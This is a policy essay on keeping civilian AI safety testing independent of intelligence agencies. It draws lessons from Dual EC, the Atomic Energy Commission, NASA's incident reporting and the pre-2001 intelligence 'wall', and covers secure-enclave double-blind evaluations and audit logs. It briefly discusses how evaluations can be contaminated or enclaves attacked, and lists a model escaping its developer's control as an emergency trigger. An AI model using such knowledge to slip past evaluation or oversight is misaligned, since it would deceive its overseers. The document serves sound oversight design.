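Good evidence supports the usual lesson from Dual EC, that formal separation fails when the civilian body depends on the security agency for expertise. Felten reported that NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time. In a draft of the section on Dual EC, Kelsey admitted to "really blowing smoke" and asked for help from somebody who understood the subject, suggesting, among others, "one of the NSA guys".

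Yet other people supplied much of the missing expertise for free. Academics told NIST about the bias, and researchers told the committee about the back door. NIST could then have generated new constants in public, which Felten said would have been easy. It left the design largely unchanged because the Defense Department was already using it and because NIST's staff did not believe the NSA would plant a back door. Kelsey also blamed an insular committee that played down outside criticism.

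NIST staff later told the reviewers that they had asked themselves whether they believed the algorithm had a back door, when they should have asked whether to accept an algorithm that could have one. By the same reasoning, if the NSA tells a civilian AI testing body that a model is safe or dangerous but will not show why, that body should not adopt the conclusion as its own.

Refusing all the NSA's advice would be a mistake, however. In the 1970s the agency suggested changes to DES, an earlier encryption standard, without explaining them. Years later, outside researchers discovered a new way of attacking such codes and found that the changes protected DES against it. But the NSA had also pushed for a shorter key, which made DES easier to break by trying every key. A civilian body without its own experts could not have told the good advice from the bad.

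Outsiders could warn NIST about Dual EC only because they could read at least a draft of the standard. A civilian body that relied on the NSA's classified test of AI models would get no such warnings, so it would need even more in-house expertise than NIST did.

### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission built America's nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and, from 1954, regulated private reactors. It is a looser comparison for AI because its conflict was between promotion and safety, but it is still useful because Congress tried several degrees of separation between the two, one after another.

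In 1961 the US Atomic Energy Commission gave its regulators their own director, but they still relied on the reactor development division for safety research. The head of that division, Milton Shaw, was more interested in building a new type of reactor. At public hearings in 1972 on emergency cooling systems, scientists from the commission's own laboratories said that it had ignored their doubts.

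Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It gave reactor licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and gave weapons and development to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. It also required the new regulator to have its own research office, which dealt with the dependence on others' research that had undermined the earlier arrangement.

After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, a presidential commission found that the former enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still influenced the new regulator's work. This may be because the regulator inherited its predecessor's staff. Congress had also left the safety of most weapons plants to the agency that ran them. Several of these plants badly contaminated their surroundings, and in 1988 Congress created an outside board to oversee them, though the board can mostly only make recommendations.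 The separation was therefore weakest where the government had the most secrets. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap because it excludes national security.

### Pilots who report to NASA

In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood a clearance to approach the airport and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

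In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, invited pilots to report mistakes and offered them limited immunity. Many did not trust an agency that could take away their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone unless they involve a crime or an accident. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days will normally escape a penalty even if the FAA learns of it some other way. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have filed more than two million reports.

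The FAA pays for the scheme, much as the Defense Department paid for part of NIST's work. This has done little harm because NASA has its own knowledge of aviation and no use for pilots' names, and a rule stops the FAA from using what it might learn. Separate funding therefore seems to matter less than expertise and a firm limit on how the information can later be used.

A civilian body could collect reports of AI incidents in the same way, but it would have more trouble hiding their source because there are only a handful of leading AI developers, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots. An engineer's description of a model might be enough to identify the company. Even with names removed, a report could still be useful to an intelligence agency if it described a flaw in widely used software.

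### Four present arrangements

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) belongs to the science ministry and GCHQ answers to the foreign secretary, but the two have been close from the start. GCHQ's director sat on the advisory board of the task force that became the institute in 2023, and GCHQ's cyber-defence centre has since reviewed the design of AISI's hardest hacking test. This somewhat resembles NIST's reliance on the NSA, but AISI employs many AI researchers of its own and publishes enough about its methods for others to find mistakes. Its weakness is legal, since its tests are voluntary and no statute protects its independence.

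The EU's AI Office has statutory power to compel compliance, and it is part of the European Commission, which does not run an intelligence agency. The Office has more difficulty finding experts. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help it assess dangerous abilities in AI models, and the AI Act lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate models. Some of the people who know most about a model may therefore be contractors, so who else they work for matters as much as the Commission's own independence.

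France opened INESIA, its institute for evaluating AI, in early 2025. According to LNE (2025), it combines four existing bodies: LNE itself, the national measurement laboratory; Inria, a computer science institute; PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms; and ANSSI, the national cyber-defence agency. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security leads INESIA together with a directorate of the economy ministry.

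The secretariat coordinates policy for the prime minister and is not a spy agency, although its role can look like control by security officials. The French Sénat reports that the secretariat's budget will rise by €23 million to €318 million in 2026, and that it is responsible for ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. France keeps ANSSI apart from the services that hack foreign networks, unlike Britain and the United States, where one agency does both. A government can therefore build expertise in cyber-defence without putting it in an agency that benefits when software flaws go unrepaired. ANSSI still works with the intelligence services, so what it learns from testing a model could reach them.

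South Korea's National Intelligence Service has for years checked security products before public bodies use them and certified the encryption inside, a role the NSA has only begun to take on for AI. A maker that wants government customers has to submit its design and source code, so the service rarely needs a legal order. The service has also begun to comment on AI products, warning in February 2025 that DeepSeek's chatbot collected too much personal data.

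The same service has also bought software for breaking into phones and computers to spy on them. Files leaked in 2015 from Hacking Team, an Italian company, revealed the purchase, and the service's director confirmed it to lawmakers. There is no public evidence that the service has exploited flaws it found while certifying products, but companies have to trust that it doesn't. South Korea has kept general AI safety outside the service by placing its AI Safety Institute in a research institute under the science ministry.

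| Body | Who employs the testers | Who sees the results | Who can compel access | Separation from intelligence services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Science ministry | The institute, the developer and other parts of government; often the public | Nobody, for safety tests | Separate minister, no statute |
| EU AI Office | European Commission, with outside experts | The Commission and the developer; other authorities in confidence | The Commission | Separate statute |
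| France's INESIA | Its four member bodies | The members and the two offices that lead it; some published work | Not INESIA itself | Separate agencies, with a defence secretariat as joint leader |
| South Korea's National Intelligence Service (product certification) | The service and approved laboratories | The service and the maker; the public sees the list of certified products | Nobody formally, but government sales depend on it | None |

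AISI has expertise but cannot compel developers to cooperate, while the EU's AI Office has that power and is still acquiring expertise. A British AI law could give AISI the power to compel while leaving it in the science ministry. It would be harder to decide whether GCHQ could then ask for what AISI had obtained. At present a developer that dislikes AISI's links with GCHQ can refuse a test, and a power to compel would remove that protection.

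### Research centres between developers and the NSA

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess the tests and the models. These centres are private organisations, often attached to universities, that do long-term work for the US government and accept strict limits on work for others. They would add independent expertise to the American scheme without a new agency. The government similarly approves cloud computing services after an outside assessor has examined them.

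The federation names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. All have worked on AI or cybersecurity and have secure buildings. The federation argues that they have no stake in whether a model counts as a covered frontier model because they do not depend on developers for funding.

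The centres would be more independent of developers than many private auditors, but not of the NSA. The NSA sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing, whose mathematicians have worked on codes for the agency for decades. The Defense Department sponsors the other three. A centre that found that the NSA had set its threshold badly would have to report this to its own customer, probably in a classified document.

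A research centre without a surveillance mandate can help to get software flaws repaired, but it can also become a source for the police. The Software Engineering Institute has done both. Its CERT Coordination Center has helped to get flaws repaired since 1988, and normally publishes them 45 days after telling the maker, whether or not a repair is ready. In 2014 the institute also used Defense Department funding to study weaknesses in Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. The FBI obtained some of the results with a subpoena and used them to identify a suspect, as a federal judge confirmed in 2016.

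The proposal would nonetheless improve on the present scheme. A centre could run the tests itself and give the NSA only the scores, so the agency would not need the model. It could also look for faults in the classified test before any developer submitted a model, without using any of the 30 days. The federation accepts that an assessor adds time and cost, but thinks both are manageable because the centres already have contracts, staff and facilities.

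The centres could be more independent under a different sponsor. Since 2014, NIST has sponsored its own cybersecurity research centre, which MITRE runs. If the Commerce Department commissioned the assessments through that centre, the assessor's contract would not depend on the NSA's goodwill. Commerce would still need to forbid MITRE from passing on what it learned, because other parts of MITRE work for the intelligence agencies.

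## Rules and technical barriers on what an inspector can take away

Even a civilian testing body will sometimes need an intelligence agency's help, and the June order already gives the NSA a direct role in judging models. Governments and developers can still limit what the agency's staff take away from an inspection. Laws and contracts forbid certain uses of the material. Technical barriers prevent inspectors from obtaining the material, so they also work against an inspector who ignores the law.

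### Legal limits

The following table applies the main legal limits to an agency that inspects an AI company's logs.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it leaves possible | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated purpose | Open-ended requests for everything | A purpose broad enough to cover almost anything | The company, before it hands anything over |
| A ban on secondary use | Searches of inspection files for spying or police work | Use of what inspectors remember | An auditor who can see the agency's searches |
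| A deletion date | Searches years later, and theft of old files | Any use before that date, and forgotten copies | Hardly anyone outside the agency |
| A short list of findings that inspectors may pass to investigators | Referrals for minor offences | Generous readings of the list | An auditor who reads each referral |
| A duty to tell the developer | Secret use of what inspectors find | Late or incomplete notice | The developer, but only for notices it receives |
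| Penalties | Misuse by people who expect to get caught | Misuse that nobody detects | Courts, if someone brings a case |

A ban on secondary use can last for decades if it has real penalties. The US Census Bureau may use people's answers only for statistics, the police cannot obtain them, and an employee who leaks them faces up to five years in prison. But Congress suspended the protection during the Second World War. In 2007 the statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson found that the bureau had given the Treasury the names of Japanese Americans in the Washington area during the suspension.

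A legislature could lift a ban on using AI logs just as quickly, and the change could cover logs the agency already held. Deleting logs early protects against this, because the agency can't use deleted logs even if the law later allows it.

### The NSA's contract with Anthropic

In May 2026 the NSA and Anthropic were finalising a classified contract that would bar the agency from using the company's models on Americans' data. According to a *New York Times* article reprinted in *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, the contract left out the phrase "any lawful use", which the Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out over, and the White House wanted the contract to be a model for other companies.

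Intelligence officials accepted the limit because the law already prohibits the NSA and CIA from gathering intelligence inside the United States and restricts what they collect on Americans abroad. By that account, the term adds little to the law. It does give Anthropic a right to object if the NSA breaks it.

The public cannot read the contract, so it is unclear what counts as Americans' data. The NSA's files contain many messages that Americans sent to foreign targets. In its February talks with the Pentagon, Anthropic was reportedly willing to let the NSA use its models on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The company's main worry was commercial data, such as Americans' locations and web browsing. If the contract makes the same distinction, an analyst could still ask the model to summarise an American's emails to a foreign target.

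The term also permits hacking abroad. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* cites a *Financial Times* story that the agency uses Mythos for this.

Anthropic would have trouble checking that the NSA keeps to the contract, because a company normally can't see what customers type on a classified network. Anthropic's engineers at the agency might notice a violation, but secrecy rules could stop them from telling their employer. The contract term also covers the NSA only as a customer, so a developer that submits a model for the 30-day review would need to negotiate its own limits.

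### Testing on the company's computers

Inspectors who question a model through the company's own interface take away only its answers, and the company can check this in its records. Those answers may still include working attacks.

Inspectors also reveal their test to the company. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out that the company receives the questions in readable form and could train on them, even by accident, which would inflate the model's later scores. They cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. The company's staff could also guess which weakness concerned an intelligence agency if, for example, the agency asked a model to attack one particular type of power-station controller.

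On-site evaluation lets inspectors see more. Arms control specialists call a version of this "managed access", which Hoibraten (2011) defines as letting people without clearance into sensitive facilities under an agreed protocol. The company can search an inspector's bag and approve the notes, but it cannot check what the inspector remembers. The agency's secrets also remain exposed. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) criticizes most proposals for private audits because they protect the developer but let it watch the test.

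### Totals and query records

An inspector who wants to know how often people misuse a model may need only totals, which the company can calculate itself. But totals can reveal information about individuals. Suppose an agency asks how many users in a city asked about explosives, and the answer is 412. It then asks about everyone in the city except one man, and the answer is 411. The agency now knows that the man asked about explosives, even though both groups were large.

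Differential privacy prevents this by adding a small random error to each answer. The company chooses a number, ε (epsilon), which sets the size of the error. If ε is 0.5, the error averages about 2, and one person's presence in the data can make any given answer at most about 1.65 (e^0.5) times as likely. The agency might get 414 and 413 and learn very little about the man. An error of 2 hardly matters in a count of thousands. An agency could average the errors away by asking the same question many times, so the company has to add up the ε of all its answers and stop answering when the total reaches a limit.

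An inspector who sees only totals has to trust the company to count honestly and will miss any misuse that nobody thought to count. Some inspectors will therefore need to search the logs themselves.

A tamper-evident record can show what inspectors searched for. The computer gives each entry a short digital fingerprint, or hash, calculated from the entry and the previous hash. If somebody alters or removes an entry, the later hashes no longer match, and an auditor who kept a copy of the latest one will notice. The record does not stop an improper search. It also misses any search of a copy of the logs held elsewhere, so it works best if the logs never leave the company.

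### The warhead inspector's red and green lights

Arms control inspectors face a harder version of the problem, because the measurements that would prove a country is dismantling a genuine nuclear warhead would also reveal the warhead's design. One solution is an information barrier. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes it as an electronic or software layer that hides the raw measurements and shows the inspector only a pass or fail result.

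Britain and Norway began to develop a simple and fairly cheap barrier in 2007, according to Mykkeltveit (2012). They agreed on a design, and each built a prototype from a gamma-ray detector and a control unit. Hoibraten explains that the unit showed a green light if it detected fissile material and a red light if it did not. The exercise used radioactive cobalt in place of fissile material.

The host could rig such a box to show green every time, and the inspector could hide a recorder in it. Designing the box jointly reduces both risks because each side knows what should be inside. Persbo and Bjorningstad argue that inspectors must still accept some uncertainty, because they can never fully confirm a warhead without opening it, which no government would allow.

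*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports a test of a method in which nobody measures the secret. The inspector compares an object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The host fires neutrons through each, and detectors behind it count the neutrons that arrive. Beforehand, the host secretly loads each detector with enough counts that a genuine warhead would bring every detector to the same total. If a genuine warhead would add 300 counts at one spot, the host loads 700 there, and the detector finishes at 1,000. A fake that let through 450 neutrons at that spot would produce a total of 1,150.

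The inspector chooses at random which set of detectors goes behind which object, so the host can't prepare a set to suit a fake. If the host is honest, the inspector sees the same number on every detector and learns nothing about the design. Cheating removes that guarantee of secrecy, which gives the host another reason to be honest.

These methods have had little practical use. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) notes that for more than fifty years, fear of leaks had kept governments from using warhead authentication.

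A single light would be too little for most AI tests, because a developer that learned only that its model had failed would not know what to fix. But the NSA's decision under the June order is whether a model counts as covered, and a barrier could in principle give the agency that yes-or-no answer without revealing anything else.

### Recent trials of private audits

Engineers can build a comparable barrier for AI with a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. Trask and colleagues explain how a developer and a tester can use one without trusting each other. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret number, which the chip uses to sign a hash of all the software in the enclave. The developer and the tester each check that this hash matches the software they agreed on. The developer then sends in the encrypted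 weights, and the tester sends in the encrypted questions. The enclave runs the program, releases only the agreed result, and shuts down.

An early trial in 2024 used public material in place of secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old model, and Britain's AISI supplied five rows of a biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

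In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first test with real secrets on both sides, using Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). AVERI, a nonprofit auditor, used unreleased questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, while Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions about harmful content in a local context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers never saw the weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the questions nor the answers. The published findings cover the method but not how safely the model behaved.

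Computing costs are falling. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a small model in an enclave on ordinary processors. Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip. Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, used eight such chips to examine the internal signals of GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), a post by a company that sells such enclaves, reports that the enclave added 33 to 38% to the running time, compared with about 5 to 7% for ordinary use. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck now.

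Schnabl and colleagues' enclave adds overhead, but it also publishes a signed statement linking the test result to the exact model, which other private tests don't do. A user can later check that the model answering a question is the one the auditors tested.

The Google trial still required a lot of trust in Google, which owned the model, ran the cloud service and verified the chip's signature. AVERI also could not inspect some of Google's code. An intelligence agency would probably want another company to run the enclave. The developer has to trust that the agency cannot break in. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves, and few organisations are better at such attacks than the NSA.

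Secrecy on both sides also has a drawback if the tester is an agency that carries out hacking operations. If the model wrote a working attack during the test, the agency could receive it without the developer knowing. The parties can decide in advance who gets the results, so a developer should insist on a copy of any software flaws the test finds, even though this would reveal part of the test.

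None of these trials involved an AI agent attacking a network. To run one that did, engineers would have to put the simulated network inside the enclave too, or open a guarded connection to it.

### The wall before September 2001

Barriers that protect secrets can also stop warnings from reaching the people who need them. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, "the wall" separated American intelligence investigations from criminal ones. According to OODA Loop, Attorney General John Ashcroft told the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, that the wall was the most important structural obstacle to preventing the attacks.

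The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 created a special court to approve surveillance of foreign agents, under different conditions from those for a criminal warrant. The wall grew out of a reasonable concern that prosecutors would use this court's orders to build ordinary criminal cases. To prevent that, judges required that the "primary purpose" of the surveillance be foreign intelligence. Grewe (2004) explains in *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing*, a study by the Commission's staff, that the Justice Department let prosecutors hear what the surveillance had found but not direct it.

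In July 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued written procedures requiring the FBI to tell prosecutors if an intelligence investigation uncovered signs of a significant federal crime. The procedures did not limit what FBI agents could tell each other, and they did not cover information from the CIA or NSA.

The FBI shared far less than the procedures allowed. It let a Justice Department office decide what prosecutors could hear, although the procedures had rejected that arrangement. The FBI's deputy director also warned that too much sharing could end an agent's career. In 2000 the surveillance court, unhappy about errors in the government's applications, made staff sign a form acknowledging the limits before they could see the material.

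The NSA went further and, from 30 December 1999, marked all its reports on Osama bin Laden's network as closed to criminal investigators unless the Justice Department office gave permission. Only some of the reports needed the restriction, but sorting them seemed too difficult.

These habits helped keep information from FBI investigators in the summer of 2001. On 11 June an FBI analyst showed photographs to New York agents who were investigating the bombing of the USS *Cole*, an American warship. One was of Khalid al-Mihdhar. The analyst had read NSA reports about Mihdhar's travels but thought the restriction forbade discussing them, and did not ask for permission. A CIA analyst at the meeting knew more but did not volunteer it. The agents left without learning that Mihdhar had a US visa.

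In late August the FBI analyst learned that Mihdhar had entered the country and asked the New York office to find him. A *Cole* investigator wanted to help, but the analyst replied that the wall allowed only intelligence agents to take part. By then the NSA had given permission to share its reports. Two weeks later Mihdhar helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

That same August, agents in Minneapolis suspected a flight student, Zacarias Moussaoui, of planning a hijacking. FBI headquarters told them not to open a criminal case, because it might hurt their chances of getting an intelligence warrant. Headquarters then decided it lacked the evidence for that warrant, and nobody thought of going back for a criminal one. The agents did not get to search Moussaoui's laptop before the attacks.

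Grewe concluded that the 1995 procedures had not controlled any of these decisions and that Ashcroft's testimony about them was unfair. The Commission's final report also called the procedures "misunderstood" and "misapplied", in a passage that National Review quotes. A former official writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, puts more of the blame on the surveillance court for enforcing the wall aggressively.

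The staff misread the rules, which is little comfort because people under pressure will misread the rules of any barrier. FBI agents had learned that sharing information could end their careers, while keeping quiet apparently carried no such risk. Three official reports in three years had warned that the procedures were not working, but attempts at reform failed, partly because Reno wanted every office involved to agree. Nobody can know whether better sharing would have prevented the attacks, but it would have given more agents a chance to look for Mihdhar sooner.

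Congress largely removed the wall in October 2001, when the Patriot Act loosened the test from "the purpose" to "a significant purpose". Prosecutors could then work much more closely with intelligence agents. The surveillance court rejected some of the new procedures in May 2002, but the government won the first appeal in the court's history that November. The FBI also stopped classifying terrorism cases as either intelligence or criminal. Information then moved more freely, but years later the FBI needed new approvals and audits to control how its staff searched it.

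### A design that lets warnings through

One design would let an intelligence agency help with a 30-day review without giving it the developer's files. Cleared staff from a civilian body such as CAISI run the tests. The NSA writes some of the hacking tasks and lends two specialists to advise on them. The model runs in an enclave in the developer's data centre, on software that both sides have checked. User logs stay on a separate system that the NSA's specialists cannot use. Only the items listed below leave the building.

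| What leaves | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, and whether the model passes the threshold | Civilian body, NSA and developer | At the end of each test |
| Flaws in other companies' software | The software's maker, the developer and CISA | Within a day; the NSA may comment but not delay |
| Totals on misuse, with random errors added | Civilian body | Weekly |
| The record of every query | An outside auditor | Continuously |
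| Emergency referrals | Whoever can act on the threat | Within hours |

Suppose that on day 12 a tester is reading a sample of flagged conversations, with codes in place of names, and finds one that describes a plan to attack a named railway station on Saturday. The tester calls the civilian body's duty officer, who is available at any hour and has a short list of reasons for a referral: a credible threat to life, an attack under way on an essential service, or a model escaping its developer's control. If the duty officer doesn't decide within an hour, the tester makes the referral anyway.

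The company then matches the code to an account and gives the police that conversation and the account details. US law already lets a company do this in an emergency. If the conversation suggests that a group abroad is involved, the duty officer sends the NSA only the same material. Police who want the user's other conversations need a warrant, and nobody searches the remaining logs for similar plans. The auditor reviews the referral the next day, and the police later report whether it was useful.

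Several features of this design respond to the failures of 2001. The tester is required, not just permitted, to report a listed threat, and faces a penalty for ignoring one or for passing on unrelated material. An honest mistake carries no penalty. Each document has its own restriction, so nobody can close a whole category of reports for convenience. The auditor also occasionally plants invented threats in the samples, because a barrier that has become too strict may otherwise go unnoticed until it blocks a real warning.

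The design would still miss most threats in the logs. In the earlier example of a service with a billion users, a sample of 5,000 flagged conversations would contain about five real plots. The detector would have flagged another 985 plotters whose conversations the testers never read. A government that finds this unacceptable could pass a law requiring companies to report the threats they notice, and lawmakers and the public could debate that law as a surveillance measure.

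Officials might also broaden the emergency list over time. The civilian body could make this visible by publishing the number of referrals each year and the share that the police found useful. Agencies would keep their other powers under this design. The FBI could still obtain a warrant for the logs, and the NSA could still seek a foreign user's conversations under surveillance law, but each would have to meet the legal conditions for doing so instead of using the safety review as a shortcut.
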